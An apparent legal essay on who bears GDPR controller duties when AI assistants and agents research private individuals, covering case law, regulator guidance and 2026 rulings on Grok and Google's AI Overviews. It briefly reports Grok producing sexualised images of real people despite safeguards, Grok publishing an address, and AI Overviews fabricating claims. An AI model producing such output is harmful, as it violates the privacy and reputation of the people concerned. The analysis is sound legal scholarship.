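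The Court held that the exemption did not protect a host against a claim under the GDPR. The directive leaves data protection questions to data protection law, so a host has the same duties under the GDPR as any other controller. The exemption can still protect it against other kinds of claim. The Court also said that checking advertisements to comply with the GDPR is not general monitoring, but Woods observes that the Court did not explain why.

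Taylor Wessing (2025) concluded that online marketplaces can't use the DSA's exemptions to avoid the GDPR either. Woods is more cautious because the DSA does not repeat the directive's wording. The DSA applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, and it is uncertain whether the Court would treat that phrase the same way.

*In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) argues that the ruling allows the GDPR to eclipse important parts of the DSA and encourages platforms to remove far more lawful expression. An assistant provider with comparable duties might likewise refuse to answer lawful questions, such as what a local politician did before entering office. That risk is a reason to be careful about what the law demands of a controller, but it doesn't show that the provider isn't one.

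The exemption may be irrelevant to an AI-written profile. It covers information that a user supplies and a company stores. In the private case, the user supplies the neighbour's name and street, and the assistant produces the rest.

### Public and private answers

*Russmedia* applies most readily when a chatbot answers in public. Grok once replied to a user on X with what seemed to be Dave Portnoy's home address, and anyone on the site could read it. The companies behind Grok and X had decided that the chatbot would reply in public, what its replies would look like and how the site would spread them. The company Russmedia had similar influence over an advertisement, and was a joint controller even though somebody else had written the text. The case against Grok's operator is stronger because it also supplied the text, although the company that runs X in Europe might share responsibility for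 the publication.

Unlike a home address, the advertisement's claim about the woman's sex life is special category data, even if the claim is false. The Court required checks before publication only for sensitive data, so xAI might not have to screen every reply for addresses. But the definition of a controller does not distinguish between sensitive and ordinary personal data.

A private answer has much less in common with the advertisement. The Court stressed that publication makes data accessible to any internet user and that copies may be impossible to erase. Neither risk arises in the same way if only the user who asked sees the neighbour's profile. The provider still determines how the answer is formatted and arranged, but it does not publish the answer.

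Providers could also use *Russmedia* in their defence, because the Court said that a marketplace has its own purpose when it publishes data for commercial or advertising purposes that "go beyond the mere provision of a service" to the advertiser. A provider that answers the question, deletes the conversation and does nothing else with it could argue that it only provides the service. Its position would be closer to Russmedia's if it reserved the right to train models on conversations or sold advertising beside them. How close depends on contract terms, which differ between consumer and business products.

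*Google Spain* is the better authority for private answers. The Court held that Google was a controller because it decided to run a service that finds and organises information. The Court did not look for a purpose beyond the search service.

### Rulings on AI output in 2026

In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court (2026) ruled against xAI over sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated without their consent. The Dutch foundation Offlimits, which combats online sexual abuse, showed that it could still get Grok to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing. The defendant companies argued that the user makes such images and merely "uses Grok as a tool".

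In an interim ruling, the judge ordered xAI to stop both generating and distributing unlawful images. xAI was the appropriate party to prevent such images because it controlled Grok's functions, whether or not it was also liable for them alongside the users. The judge also provisionally found that making the video breached the GDPR. This suggests that an AI provider may have to answer for what its product does with personal data even if nobody publishes the result.

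Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, interprets the ruling under *Russmedia* and considers that it goes further, because Grok generates the content itself. Jahangir's comparison is reasonable, but the judgment does not mention *Russmedia*. The judge accepted that xAI was a controller because the company's privacy policy identified it as one, and needed this only to establish that a Dutch court could hear the case. An assistant provider with a differently worded policy could still dispute that it is a controller.

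A German court has examined more closely who is responsible for text that an AI compiles from web pages. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In May 2026, a Munich regional court granted two publishing companies an injunction over them, and PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the court's written reasons. The overviews had answered "Yes" to a search that linked the publishers to scams, and had connected them with unrelated companies. The first source they cited didn't mention the publishers.

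German courts had long treated search companies as only indirectly responsible for the pages they link to. The Munich court refused to extend that treatment to AI Overviews because Google's software had arranged the material under its own headings, in its own words, and added claims that none of the sources contained. The victims couldn't sue the websites over statements the websites had never made. The court also saw no need to give the feature the protection search gets, since people can use the internet without AI summaries.

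The court also rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers. It found that Google could compare an overview with its sources, even without contacting anyone, and had failed to do so after the publishers complained. The court did not cite *GC and Others*, but a finding about what Google can check would be relevant to an operator's "powers and capabilities" in a data protection case.

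The ruling has limits as a precedent. It applied German law on the reputation of companies, which the GDPR does not protect. The court did not decide who the controller was, or whether Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains. Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management.

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm decision under unfair competition law that Germany's Federal Court of Justice may now review. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. None of these cases involved a profile of a private individual, but they make it harder for a provider to claim that it only passes on content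 from the web.

### What providers can say in reply

Providers are unlikely to avoid being controllers by objecting that they don't know whom their users will look up, since Google made the same objection in *Google Spain* and lost. In *Russmedia*, the Court based the duty to check advertisements on what a marketplace knows or ought to know about them in general. Every provider of a chatbot with web search knows in general that people look each other up. Meta's AI itself suggested the question that led it to name two children in Utah. The provider's software also has the neighbour's name before it sends the first query, whereas Google had not been given a name to look for when it indexed *La Vanguardia*.

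The objection that the user supplies the purpose is harder to answer, because it depends on what counts as the processing. If the processing is "finding out about the neighbour", the user chose the purpose and the provider only helped, but if it is "running a service that researches anyone on request", the provider chose the purpose. In *Google Spain*, the Court took the second approach. It asked who determined the purposes and means of the search engine's activity, not why a particular person had searched for Costeja González. It did so because the search engine's activity affected people's privacy beyond the effect of the original publication. An assistant that combines scattered facts also has such an additional effect.

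Even if the provider is a controller, the user may be one too. An advertiser with its own purpose was a joint controller with Russmedia, and a user who wants a profile of a neighbour may also have a purpose. The argument that the provider is responsible is good, and much stronger than the argument that it is solely responsible. The second argument may fail altogether for the recruitment firm, which clearly has its own reasons for investigating the applicant. The provider can also argue that it only wants to be paid for the service, which the Board does not count as a purpose.

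Finally, a company can be the controller even when its software is general-purpose. Google's search engine treated personal data like any other information, and the Court still held that Google was the controller. Providers may reply that general-purpose software has no purpose, and compare an assistant to a word processor. The maker of a word processor is not the controller of every letter people write with it, and if it stores the letters on its own servers, it is normally a processor, like the cloud company in the Board's example. But the writer of a letter decides what goes into it, while someone who asks an assistant for a profile leaves much of that decision to a service that the provider designed and operates.

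The objection does succeed when a hobbyist self-hosts the model. The model's developer can't see the searches, change the filters or delete the finished profile. No company runs the assistant as a service, and the hobbyist makes the choices that would make a provider the controller.

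## The case that the user is the controller

When a recruitment firm asks an AI assistant to research an applicant, the firm chooses the applicant, has its own reason for wanting the profile and will act on it. Regulators writing about AI agents mostly have organisations like this in mind, and they hold the organisation responsible. Someone who looks up a neighbour also chooses the person and has a reason, but the GDPR may not apply to what private individuals do at home.

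### Organisations that use an agent

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) for organisations that use AI agents, treats an agent as a means of processing personal data. An organisation that chooses an agent for a task has chosen its means of processing, and it remains responsible for how the agent carries out the task.

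The AEPD recommends imagining people in the agent's place. Suppose an employee has to travel for work. The employer could ask an office assistant to book the trip, hire a travel agency, or set up an agent that detects the trip in the employee's diary and buys the tickets. The employer faces the same questions about purpose, lawful ground and necessary data in each case. A travel agency would be the employer's processor, and in the AEPD's view so is a company that supplies a complete agent as a service. On this reasoning, the recruitment firm is the controller and the AI assistant's provider is its processor.

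The agent's autonomy doesn't change who the controller is, because the AEPD regards the degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision. It describes four levels, from an agent that only makes proposals to one that acts while a human watches. A firm that lets an agent work through hundreds of websites on its own has chosen the last level. The firm also can't blame the recruiter who typed the request or was supposed to check the result. Employees have some responsibility, but it doesn't replace the firm's duty to choose and design the system carefully.

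The AEPD warns that "deep research" agents could scrape scattered personal data on a massive scale and produce exhaustive reports on individuals without a legitimate basis. Its suggested controls include a list of approved services, a limit on the number of steps, and filters on what the agent requests and receives. A firm that builds its own agent can set all of these, while a firm with a standard subscription can set only those the provider offers. The AEPD still expects the subscribing firm to consider alternatives if the service isn't good enough.

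The comparison with a travel agency may make the provider look more like a processor than it is, because booking a trip requires few decisions about which personal data to use. If the recruitment firm instead hired a private investigator to find out everything about the applicant, the investigator would decide which records to look for. The Board treats an accounting firm with that much freedom as a controller. So the result of the AEPD's method depends on what kind of human is substituted for the agent. The AEPD also accepts that an agent can add purposes to the processing, and that its developers, the people who configure it and its users all shape its behaviour.

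The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also emphasises the organisation's responsibility. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI, rejects the idea that agents are legal entities that an organisation can blame for errors. Developers and deployers may lose full control over what an agent does, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

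This supports holding the recruitment firm responsible, but not solely responsible. Elsewhere in the report, the ICO makes organisations responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate", which could include both the firm and the provider. It also lists how controller and processor roles are divided along the supply chain as one of the new risks. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out that the report is expressly neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations. Data Protection Report (2026) describes one of the report's future scenarios, in which highly capable agents cause harm while working exactly as intended, including a loss of privacy when they collate information from many sources.

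### Choosing an autonomous system

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an organisation should answer for choices it leaves to software. They reason that deciding to use a system that can determine purposes and means is itself a decision about purposes and means, so the organisation can't separate itself from what the system does later.

One example is the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

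The argument works well against a controller that blames its software. It is less useful for deciding who the controller is, because Reed and colleagues start with an organisation that already has that role. If choosing an automated tool always made someone a controller, anyone who typed a name into Google would be a controller of how Google selects and ranks the results, a conclusion that *Google Spain* does not support.

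Reed and colleagues also explain that holding only the user responsible can be unfair because the law then makes users liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. The developer knows some of the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, while customers know their own use but not those weaknesses. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or be unaware of the risks they have created. Some risks appear only when different companies' technologies interact.

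The researchers would keep primary responsibility with the organisation using the AI, but would also regulate its suppliers. (Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research.) They add that the GDPR's apparently absolute duties are closer to due diligence in practice, because regulators publish guidance and are reluctant to punish isolated failures severely. A recruitment firm that restricted its agent to professional sources could therefore expect milder treatment than one that let it search everywhere.

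Lawyers have had much the same disagreement about cloud storage. The Board's view that the customer is normally the controller and the cloud company a processor goes back to a 2012 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities. Fischer's *Re-thinking the Allocation of Roles under the GDPR* criticises this view. Article 4(7) gives purposes and means equal weight, and the EU's legislators kept both after considering whether the means should count, but the authorities gave most weight to the customer's initial choice.

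Fischer argues that cloud companies determine some of the essential means of storage, so the usual view makes customers responsible for decisions they can't make. Fischer proposes treating both parties as joint controllers. The criticism is stronger for an AI assistant, because an assistant selects new data about the applicant, whereas a storage company keeps the files a customer gives it.

### What contract terms can settle

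A contract that names the assistant provider as the recruitment firm's processor is consistent with the AEPD's position. But the AEPD warns that contracts for online services often don't fit local law, and that suppliers change the terms, and sometimes the service itself, without notice. It expects the controller to review the terms when choosing the service and for as long as it uses it. A small recruitment firm may lack both the time to do this and the power to negotiate, so if it disagrees with a change, it may have no real choice but to cancel.

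A consumer service may describe its role differently. xAI's privacy policy, for example, named the company as a controller. But a company can accept that it is the controller of its account holders' data without accepting that it is the controller of data about their neighbours, so a general statement in a privacy policy doesn't settle who the controller of a particular profile is.

A provider could also prohibit users from compiling information on private individuals. If a user broke that rule, the provider could argue that the user had pursued a purpose the provider never approved, like a recruiter who uses the firm's account to look up an ex-partner. But the rule would also be evidence that the provider helps decide whom its assistant may profile, which is one of the essential means. The rule would matter little if the assistant carried out the forbidden searches anyway, because the Board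 looks at what the parties actually do.

### The household exemption

A user who compiles a profile for private purposes may be outside the GDPR, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts an individual's purely personal or household activity. The 1995 directive contained the same exemption, and two judgments about that directive set the exemption's limits.

Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. In late 1998, she used her home computer to set up web pages with information for parishioners. The pages described Lindqvist and 18 colleagues, including their work and hobbies, in mildly humorous terms, and for several of them gave family circumstances, a telephone number and other details. She also wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. She was fined 4,000 Swedish kronor, or about €450, according to the CJEU's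 press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003).

The Court held that the exemption did not cover the pages. According to the passage quoted by Out-Law News, it applies only to activities in the course of people's private or family life. Lindqvist had no commercial motive, and most of what she had written was harmless, but she had published the data on the internet, where they were "accessible to an indefinite number of people".

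The second case concerned recordings that were not published. Unknown people had attacked František Ryneš and his family for several years and had repeatedly broken their windows. In October 2007, he fixed a camera under the eaves of his house. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, without sound, on a hard disk that only he could access. When the disk was full, new recordings replaced the old ones. Within days, somebody shot at a window with a catapult, and the recording helped to identify two suspects.

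One of the suspects questioned whether the camera was lawful. The Czech data protection authority found that Ryneš had broken the law by recording people in the street without their consent and failing to inform them or notify the authority. The CJEU had to decide in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) whether his recordings were a household activity.

The court held that the exemption did not apply. The exemption limits a fundamental right, so courts must interpret it narrowly, and it covers only activities that are "purely" personal. Letters and address books qualify, even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. The camera did not qualify because it covered a public space and was therefore "directed outwards from the private setting" of the man who used it.

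The neighbour has a good argument from *Ryneš* that the household exemption does not cover the user. The exemption did not protect Ryneš, even though he kept his recordings to himself and had a better reason than curiosity. An AI agent that visits 30 websites to learn about the person next door also reaches well beyond the user's home. The resulting profile concerns the neighbour's private life by design, not incidentally as an address book might.

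To claim the exemption for personal or household activity, the user can rely on recital 18, part of the explanatory text before the GDPR's articles. The directive gave correspondence and keeping addresses as examples of exempt activities. *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* (gdpr-info.eu) adds social networking and other online activity in a personal or household context. Many people look up a new acquaintance or a possible babysitter. If every such search were "directed outwards", the exemption would cover very little of what people do online, and they might have to notify everyone they looked up. The user's search also differs from a street camera, which records every passer-by, because the user is looking for information about one person.

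The case law does not settle which argument should prevail. A court would probably exempt someone who searched for a neighbour once out of curiosity and kept the result private. It might be less willing to exempt someone who had an agent check the neighbour's social media accounts every night and save any changes, because that would be closer to continuous surveillance.

### How a private user loses the exemption

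A user who posts the neighbour's profile on an open website does much the same as Lindqvist did and loses the household exemption. The same is probably true of a user who asks Grok about a neighbour in a public conversation on X, since anyone can read the reply. Showing the profile to a spouse would normally still be a household activity.

A message group for 200 local residents is a harder case. Its membership is limited, so the profile doesn't reach an indefinite number of people, but many members may be strangers to the user. *Data subjects as controllers*, by Moerel and Storm, describes a 2009 opinion from the EU's data protection authorities that dealt with a similar problem on social networks. Under that opinion, whether users were exempt depended partly on whether every member of the network could see their profiles.

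Under the 2009 opinion, it also matters whether the user was acting for a company or pursuing commercial, political or charitable goals. Recital 18 likewise limits the exemption to activities with no connection to a professional or commercial activity. A landlord who researches a prospective tenant for a rental business therefore can't rely on the exemption, even if the search is done at home. An unpaid volunteer who profiles donors for a political party probably can't either. Similarly, the Court refused to exempt the Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes while preaching, although they weren't running a business.

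If someone compiles a profile out of curiosity and publishes it a month later, the search may have been exempt, but the publication isn't. If they planned to publish from the start, even the search is hard to describe as purely personal.

Losing the exemption does not make the profile unlawful. In *Ryneš*, the Court said the law could still take account of the homeowner's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. Someone who researches a neighbour after receiving threats could make a similar argument, but it would be much less convincing from someone who was merely curious. Anti-doxxing statutes may separately limit publication.

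### If nobody answers to the neighbour

If the user is the only possible controller and the exemption applies, the neighbour has nobody to ask for a copy of the profile or a correction. Hamburg's data protection authority raised this problem in a July 2024 discussion paper. It took the view that large language models do not store personal data, and concluded that the deployer of a chatbot, not the provider of the underlying model, should answer people's requests about the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

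Moerel and Storm object that this could leave nobody responsible when consumers use a chatbot, because the consumer would often be exempt and the Hamburg view would release the model's provider. Their objection holds if the consumer counts as the deployer. But the company that offers a consumer chatbot usually both develops and deploys the model, so it could be responsible as deployer.

Under the last sentence of recital 18, the GDPR "applies to controllers or processors which provide the means" for personal or household processing (gdpr-info.eu). An assistant provider therefore can't claim its customer's exemption. Article 2(2)(c) also rules this out, because it exempts only natural persons.

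But recital 18 alone doesn't guarantee the neighbour an answer, because it doesn't determine whether the provider is a controller or a processor. If the provider is the controller, the neighbour can send requests to it. If it is only a processor, it still has duties, such as keeping the data secure, but the main duties towards the neighbour belong to the controller, which would be the exempt user.

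A provider could even use the recital in its defence. The words "or processors" suggest that the EU's legislators expected some companies to provide services to households without becoming controllers. A company that stores a family's address book might be one. And although a recital can help interpret the GDPR, it can't make a company a controller if Article 4(7) does not.

Recital 18 therefore closes the gap in protection only if the provider is a controller for other reasons, such as those the Court gave in *Google Spain*. Given the Court's broad reading of control, the risk of leaving people without protection is a reason for judges to accept that argument. It isn't enough by itself, because the household exemption already allows someone to write gossip about the neighbours in a private diary without owing them any duties under the GDPR. A diary differs from an AI profile in that no company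 searches the web for the diarist, selects the facts and keeps a copy.

### Fairness to consumers

Moerel and Storm think that consumers should not be controllers, whether or not they are exempt. In their view, consumers have no meaningful influence on a chatbot's purposes and means beyond choosing to use it, and a company that launches a new technology should not be able to transfer its legal responsibilities to them.

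Moerel and Storm base this objection on a May 2024 report by the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce. The taskforce considered it unfair for a company to shift the risks of its business onto data subjects, for example through terms that make them responsible for what they type. It reasoned that because OpenAI had made ChatGPT available to the public, the company had to expect people to enter personal data sooner or later. If those data became part of the model and reached other users, OpenAI would remain responsible and should not argue that it had prohibited people from entering them.

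Moerel and Storm also draw a parallel with the early years of social networks, when the companies argued that users were responsible for the personal data they chose to publish. In the 2009 opinion, the authorities held that the companies were controllers because they provided the means of processing and basic services such as registering and deleting accounts. Many individual users were exempt. An assistant provider also supplies the means of processing, and it does more of the processing than a social network that displays what its users write.

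The ICO does not leave everything to consumers, because it thinks they are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to maintain safeguards for an agent without help, or to deal with problems when its work is too fast or complex to follow. It therefore expects suppliers to put good governance in place before they sell an agent, and to ensure that it suits their customers and the tasks.

The fairness objection is weaker when the user sets out to investigate somebody. The taskforce was concerned that people would enter personal data into ChatGPT and that OpenAI might reuse it. A user who asks a chatbot for everything about a neighbour wants personal data and has chosen whose data to seek, whereas someone who pastes in a colleague's email may give no thought to the colleague's data. The user investigating a neighbour can also direct the search over many messages, so some consumers still have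 influence after they decide to use the chatbot.

Under Article 5(1)(a), the controller owes a duty of fairness to the people whose data it processes. It is hard to use this duty to decide who the controller is, because one has to know that before applying it. In the private case, the data subject is the neighbour, so a rule that prevents companies from shifting risks onto data subjects does not obviously protect a user who is investigating the neighbour.

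The fairness objection is more convincing against making the consumer the only controller than against making the consumer one of several. A consumer normally can't delete the provider's logs, correct how the assistant tells apart two people with the same name, or prevent the next user from obtaining the same profile. Sharing the role would avoid most of this unfairness, because the provider would keep its own duties.

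### The self-hosted case

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no assistant provider to share responsibility. The AEPD sees no need for further analysis of responsibility when an agent runs entirely locally. A recruitment firm that profiled an applicant this way would be the controller and, leaving aside any outside services its agent used, the only company responsible, because it would have chosen the applicant, the model, the tools and how long to keep the profile.

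The AEPD's guide does not cover domestic use, although it notes that such use may also have legal implications. A hobbyist makes the same choices as the self-hosting firm, but may be exempt. If so, the neighbour has no one to hold responsible under the GDPR for the finished profile. Recital 18 helps little, because no company runs the assistant for the hobbyist. The model's developer supplied part of the means in the everyday sense, but does not process the neighbour's data when the hobbyist searches.

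The gap is therefore more serious in the self-hosted case than in the private case, where the provider may well be a controller. How much this matters depends partly on how well self-hosted models work. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3 Coder found far fewer facts per person than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better open-weight models would let more people compile detailed profiles, and no company could refuse the request or delete the result.

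The hobbyist can lose the exemption in the same ways as any other private user. If they publish the neighbour's profile or use the software to screen tenants for a business, they become a controller with no assistant provider to share the duties. If they put the assistant on a website and let strangers search for anyone, they become an assistant provider themselves, and the reasoning in *Google Spain* could apply to them too.

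## The part of those who supply only the model, the search tool or the data

A hobbyist who runs an open-weight model at home relies on several companies. One trained the model, another runs the search tool, and a third may have collected the address records that the searches find. Commercial assistants depend on the same kinds of supplier. None of these companies chose whom to profile, and most will never see the finished profile. But several of them handle the person's data, and some collected it long before the user asked for a profile.

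### Model developers

A developer that only publishes its model's weights never receives the neighbour's name or the profile, so it is neither a controller nor a processor for the search. It may have been a controller earlier, when it chose the model's training data.

A developer that sells access to a model runs the model on its own servers. Suppose a start-up builds a research assistant for recruiters and pays a developer each time the assistant uses its model. The applicant's name, the text of the pages the assistant has opened and the draft profile all pass through the developer's servers. The AEPD regards as a processor any outside service that receives personal data to perform part of a task, and it mentions language models as an example. If the developer trained its next model on the data, it would become a controller for that use, as any processor would.

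The developer trained the model to propose each search and select the facts, so one could argue that the developer does more than a processor may, even if it keeps nothing. But whoever builds the assistant can change this behaviour a great deal, as Chen and colleagues found when Gemini refused far less often in their software than in Google's own research product. The developer also trained the model before anyone had named an applicant, and for every kind of request, most of which don't involve looking people up.

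The best authority for holding the developer responsible is *IAB Europe*, where an association became a joint controller by writing rules that its members had to follow. A developer that sells access to its model and blocks requests that break its usage rules has comparable influence, but to be a joint controller it would also need a purpose of its own beyond being paid. The developers of the big consumer chatbots can't argue that they supply only the model, because they also run the assistant.

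### What a deployer must check about the model

The model may itself contain facts about the neighbour from its training data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (2024) considered the case of a model that one company trained unlawfully and another deploys. The Board leaves national authorities to determine from the facts of each case who controls which processing, and whether the two companies are joint controllers. If each is a controller, each must be able to show that its own processing is lawful.

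The Board expects the start-up to make an appropriate assessment of where the training data came from and whether the model results from a GDPR infringement, particularly one that an authority or a court has already found. The start-up should consider, for instance, whether the data came from a security breach. How thorough the assessment has to be depends on the risks to the people whose data went into the model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law. Authorities may take that declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive. A small company can hardly inspect a large developer's training data, so it will probably have to rely on the developer's documentation and on regulators' published decisions.

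Unlawful training by the developer can also affect the start-up. An authority can order the developer to erase the training data or, if that is proportionate, the model itself. The developer may also have to tell its customers when it erases or corrects somebody's data. If the start-up relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal ground, it must weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned, and the unlawful training counts in that weighing. So do any filters that the developer built in and the start-up can't bypass, since they may stop the model from disclosing what it has memorised.

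The Board's passage on anonymous models matters most for profiles. If a developer can demonstrate that using its model involves no personal data, the Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, even if the model was trained unlawfully. Merely asserting that the model is anonymous isn't enough. But the GDPR does apply to personal data that a company collects once the model is in use. If an agent looks up the neighbour and finds an address on a website, the assistant's provider is responsible for that address, even if it has proved that the model itself contains nothing about the neighbour.

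### Search engines, browsers and connectors

The AEPD classifies the outside services an agent uses by the data they exchange with it. A service that provides a shop's opening hours or a share price, and can't link the request to a particular user, has no role under data protection law. One that receives personal data to carry out part of the task is a processor. A body that supplies personal data from its own records, such as a public register, is a separate controller, so the data pass from one controller to another.

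A company that the organisation has hired is different, even if it also supplies personal data. The AEPD's Spanish text gives the example of an agent that fetches an employee's billing details from a car rental agency under contract to the employer, and treats the agency as a processor. (The English translation mistakenly has two controllers here.)

The AEPD wrote this for organisations and doesn't discuss particular search products. The table below applies its reasoning to the tools an agent is likely to use when it researches a person. In the private case, if the assistant provider is the controller, it would take the organisation's place.

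| Tool | What the supplier handles | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search interface | The name in the query; the links and extracts it returns | Controller for its index and results; processor for the query | It becomes a controller for the query if it keeps it to improve its rankings or sell advertising |
| Browser software on the customer's own machine | Nothing | None | It has a role if the software reports back which pages the agent opened |
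| Browser that the supplier runs remotely | The address and contents of every page the agent opens | Processor | It becomes a controller if it records sessions for its own use |
| Connector to the recruitment firm's own files | Emails, CVs and interview notes | Processor | It becomes a controller if it reuses the contents |
| Connector to another company's records | The request and the records that come back | Processor for passing them on; the other company is a controller for its records | The other company may be a processor if it keeps the records for the recruitment firm |
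| People-search database | The name in the query; addresses, phone numbers and relatives from its own files | Controller | Little, because it chose the records before the request arrived |

The search company is the hardest supplier to classify because it both receives and supplies personal data. It can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another, since *Fashion ID* requires a separate answer for each. Under *Google Spain*, a search company is the controller for finding, storing and arranging pages about people, and that reasoning does not depend on whether a person or a program typed the name. For handling the query that contains the neighbour's name, the company is probably a processor if the contract allows it to use the query only to return results.

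Ranking falls somewhere between the two. The search company ranks pages in response to the assistant's query, but by criteria that the assistant provider can't see or change. It makes more sense to treat ranking as part of the search company's own activity, because the list of results was what concerned the Court in *Google Spain*. The neighbour could then ask the search company to remove a link from the results for their name. If the company applied removals to its interface for agents as well as to its public website, one request would affect every assistant that used that interface.

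A connector can also bring in suppliers that the recruitment firm never chose and has never heard of. The AEPD warns that an agent may, by mistake or because of an attack, give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a service such as a news site. The AEPD expects the controller to document where the data go and to identify every outside party and its role. The firm can do this in advance only if it restricts its agent to a fixed list of services.

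### Companies that collect the data in advance

Much of what an agent finds about a private person comes from businesses that scraped it earlier, meaning they used software to copy information from websites in bulk. The Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give the most detailed European guidance on who is responsible for scraped data. The Board adopted this version on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, so the wording may change.

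According to the draft, the company that scrapes the data isn't necessarily the controller. If an AI developer hires a scraper to build a training dataset and gives it documented instructions, in particular about sources and categories of data, the scraper may be a processor. If the scraper has already built the dataset and the developer reuses it, each is in principle a controller for its own processing, and the scraper isn't responsible for the reuse. They can be joint controllers if they decide on the purposes and means together. In the Board's example, two organisations agree to develop a model and jointly set the criteria for collecting the data. One scrapes the data and the other develops the model, but they are jointly responsible for both activities.

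These guidelines cover scraping to train generative AI, not an agent that fetches pages to answer a question about a neighbour. They also leave out data brokers that scrape data and hold it for others without intending to train a model. Those brokers are the businesses most likely to have the neighbour's address, and the GDPR still applies to them.

The draft is still a useful comparison because it applies the ordinary definition of a controller. A company that scrapes on request is a processor only if its customer tells it where to look and what to collect. A recruiter who asks for "everything" about an applicant specifies neither, and the assistant provider's standing instructions may not either. If the agent uses an outside scraping service that picks its own sources, the service makes choices the Board reserves to controllers, but if it only copies pages the agent has picked, it looks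 like a processor.

A people-search company, like the scraper whose dataset already exists, is a controller for its files and for disclosing them, and it has duties towards the people in them. Before the assistant sent it a name, the company had decided whom to include, which records to combine, how long to keep them and who may buy them. Those decisions determine the essential means of processing, and the company has its own commercial purpose. Its role as controller does not relieve the assistant provider or the recruitment firm of responsibility for what they do with an address once they have it.

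### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, is a good test of these distinctions because it built its own database, but its customers start each search. Its software copies photographs of faces from public websites and turns each face into a list of numbers that a computer can compare with others. By October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images. A customer, typically a police force or security agency, uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify. Clearview returns up to 120 similar pictures with links to the pages they came from, sometimes with the name and description on a social media profile. The customer decides whether the pictures show the same person.

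In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million and served an enforcement notice on it. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) records that the ICO was satisfied that Clearview was a controller and had broken rules, including those on lawful grounds, notice, access and erasure. The data protection authorities of Greece, Austria and the Netherlands have also treated Clearview as a controller.

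Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which ruled in 2023. Nobody disputed that Clearview was the controller for creating and maintaining the database. For the individual searches, the tribunal found that Clearview and its customer were joint controllers. They both determined the means, since the customer supplied the photograph and Clearview did the matching. Clearview also determined the purposes, because its terms limited customers to uses it approved of, namely law enforcement and national security.

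If courts applied the point about purposes generally, it would cover many suppliers of models and search tools, because their terms often prohibit certain uses. But a cloud company doesn't decide why its customers store lawful files just by banning illegal ones. Clearview's terms were much narrower, limiting the whole service to one field of work. A people-search company that sells only to landlords would resemble Clearview in this respect, while a general search interface would not. The tribunal also described Clearview as a processor at both stages, without explaining how it could be both controller and processor for the same operations.

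The reasoning about means is more useful. Clearview was a joint controller because it did the matching, even though its customers chose whom to search for. An assistant provider generally does more. Clearview left customers to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, whereas an assistant usually determines which records belong to the applicant and then writes the conclusions. If Clearview wasn't just its customers' processor, it is hard to see why the assistant provider would be. A provider could reply that it has no database of its own and doesn't limit its customers to one purpose.

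However, the finding of joint control has little weight as precedent. The First-tier Tribunal then ruled that UK data protection law didn't apply to Clearview, because the company was serving foreign states. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal set that decision aside. It preserved the findings of fact, held that the ICO had been entitled to act, and sent the case back to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

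### Suppliers outside Europe

The Upper Tribunal's ruling was about jurisdiction, which matters here because many companies that supply models, search tools and personal data are American. Under Article 3(2)(b), the GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there, and the UK version has an equivalent rule. Clearview argued that only its customers did any monitoring. Had the tribunal accepted this, a foreign people-search company could have made the same argument about European recruiters who use its service.

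The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument on two grounds. First, it held that monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone, possibly another controller, can later use them for profiling, even if no human is watching. Slaughter and May's *London calling* describes the ICO's comparison with a camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors guests even if nobody looks at the recording. Second, and in the alternative, the tribunal held that it was enough that Clearview's processing related to monitoring by its customers. The second ground means that a supplier can fall under the GDPR as a separate controller, whether or not it shares control of each search.

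Looking up one person once may be enough to count as monitoring. The First-tier Tribunal thought that finding out where someone had been, what they did for a living or whom they associated with was monitoring, even from a single search, but that merely identifying them was not. It also discussed *Soriano*, an earlier English case in which the Court of Appeal considered it arguable that collecting and organising information about a man from the internet for an article was monitoring. An agent that researches an applicant in London collects and organises information in much the same way.

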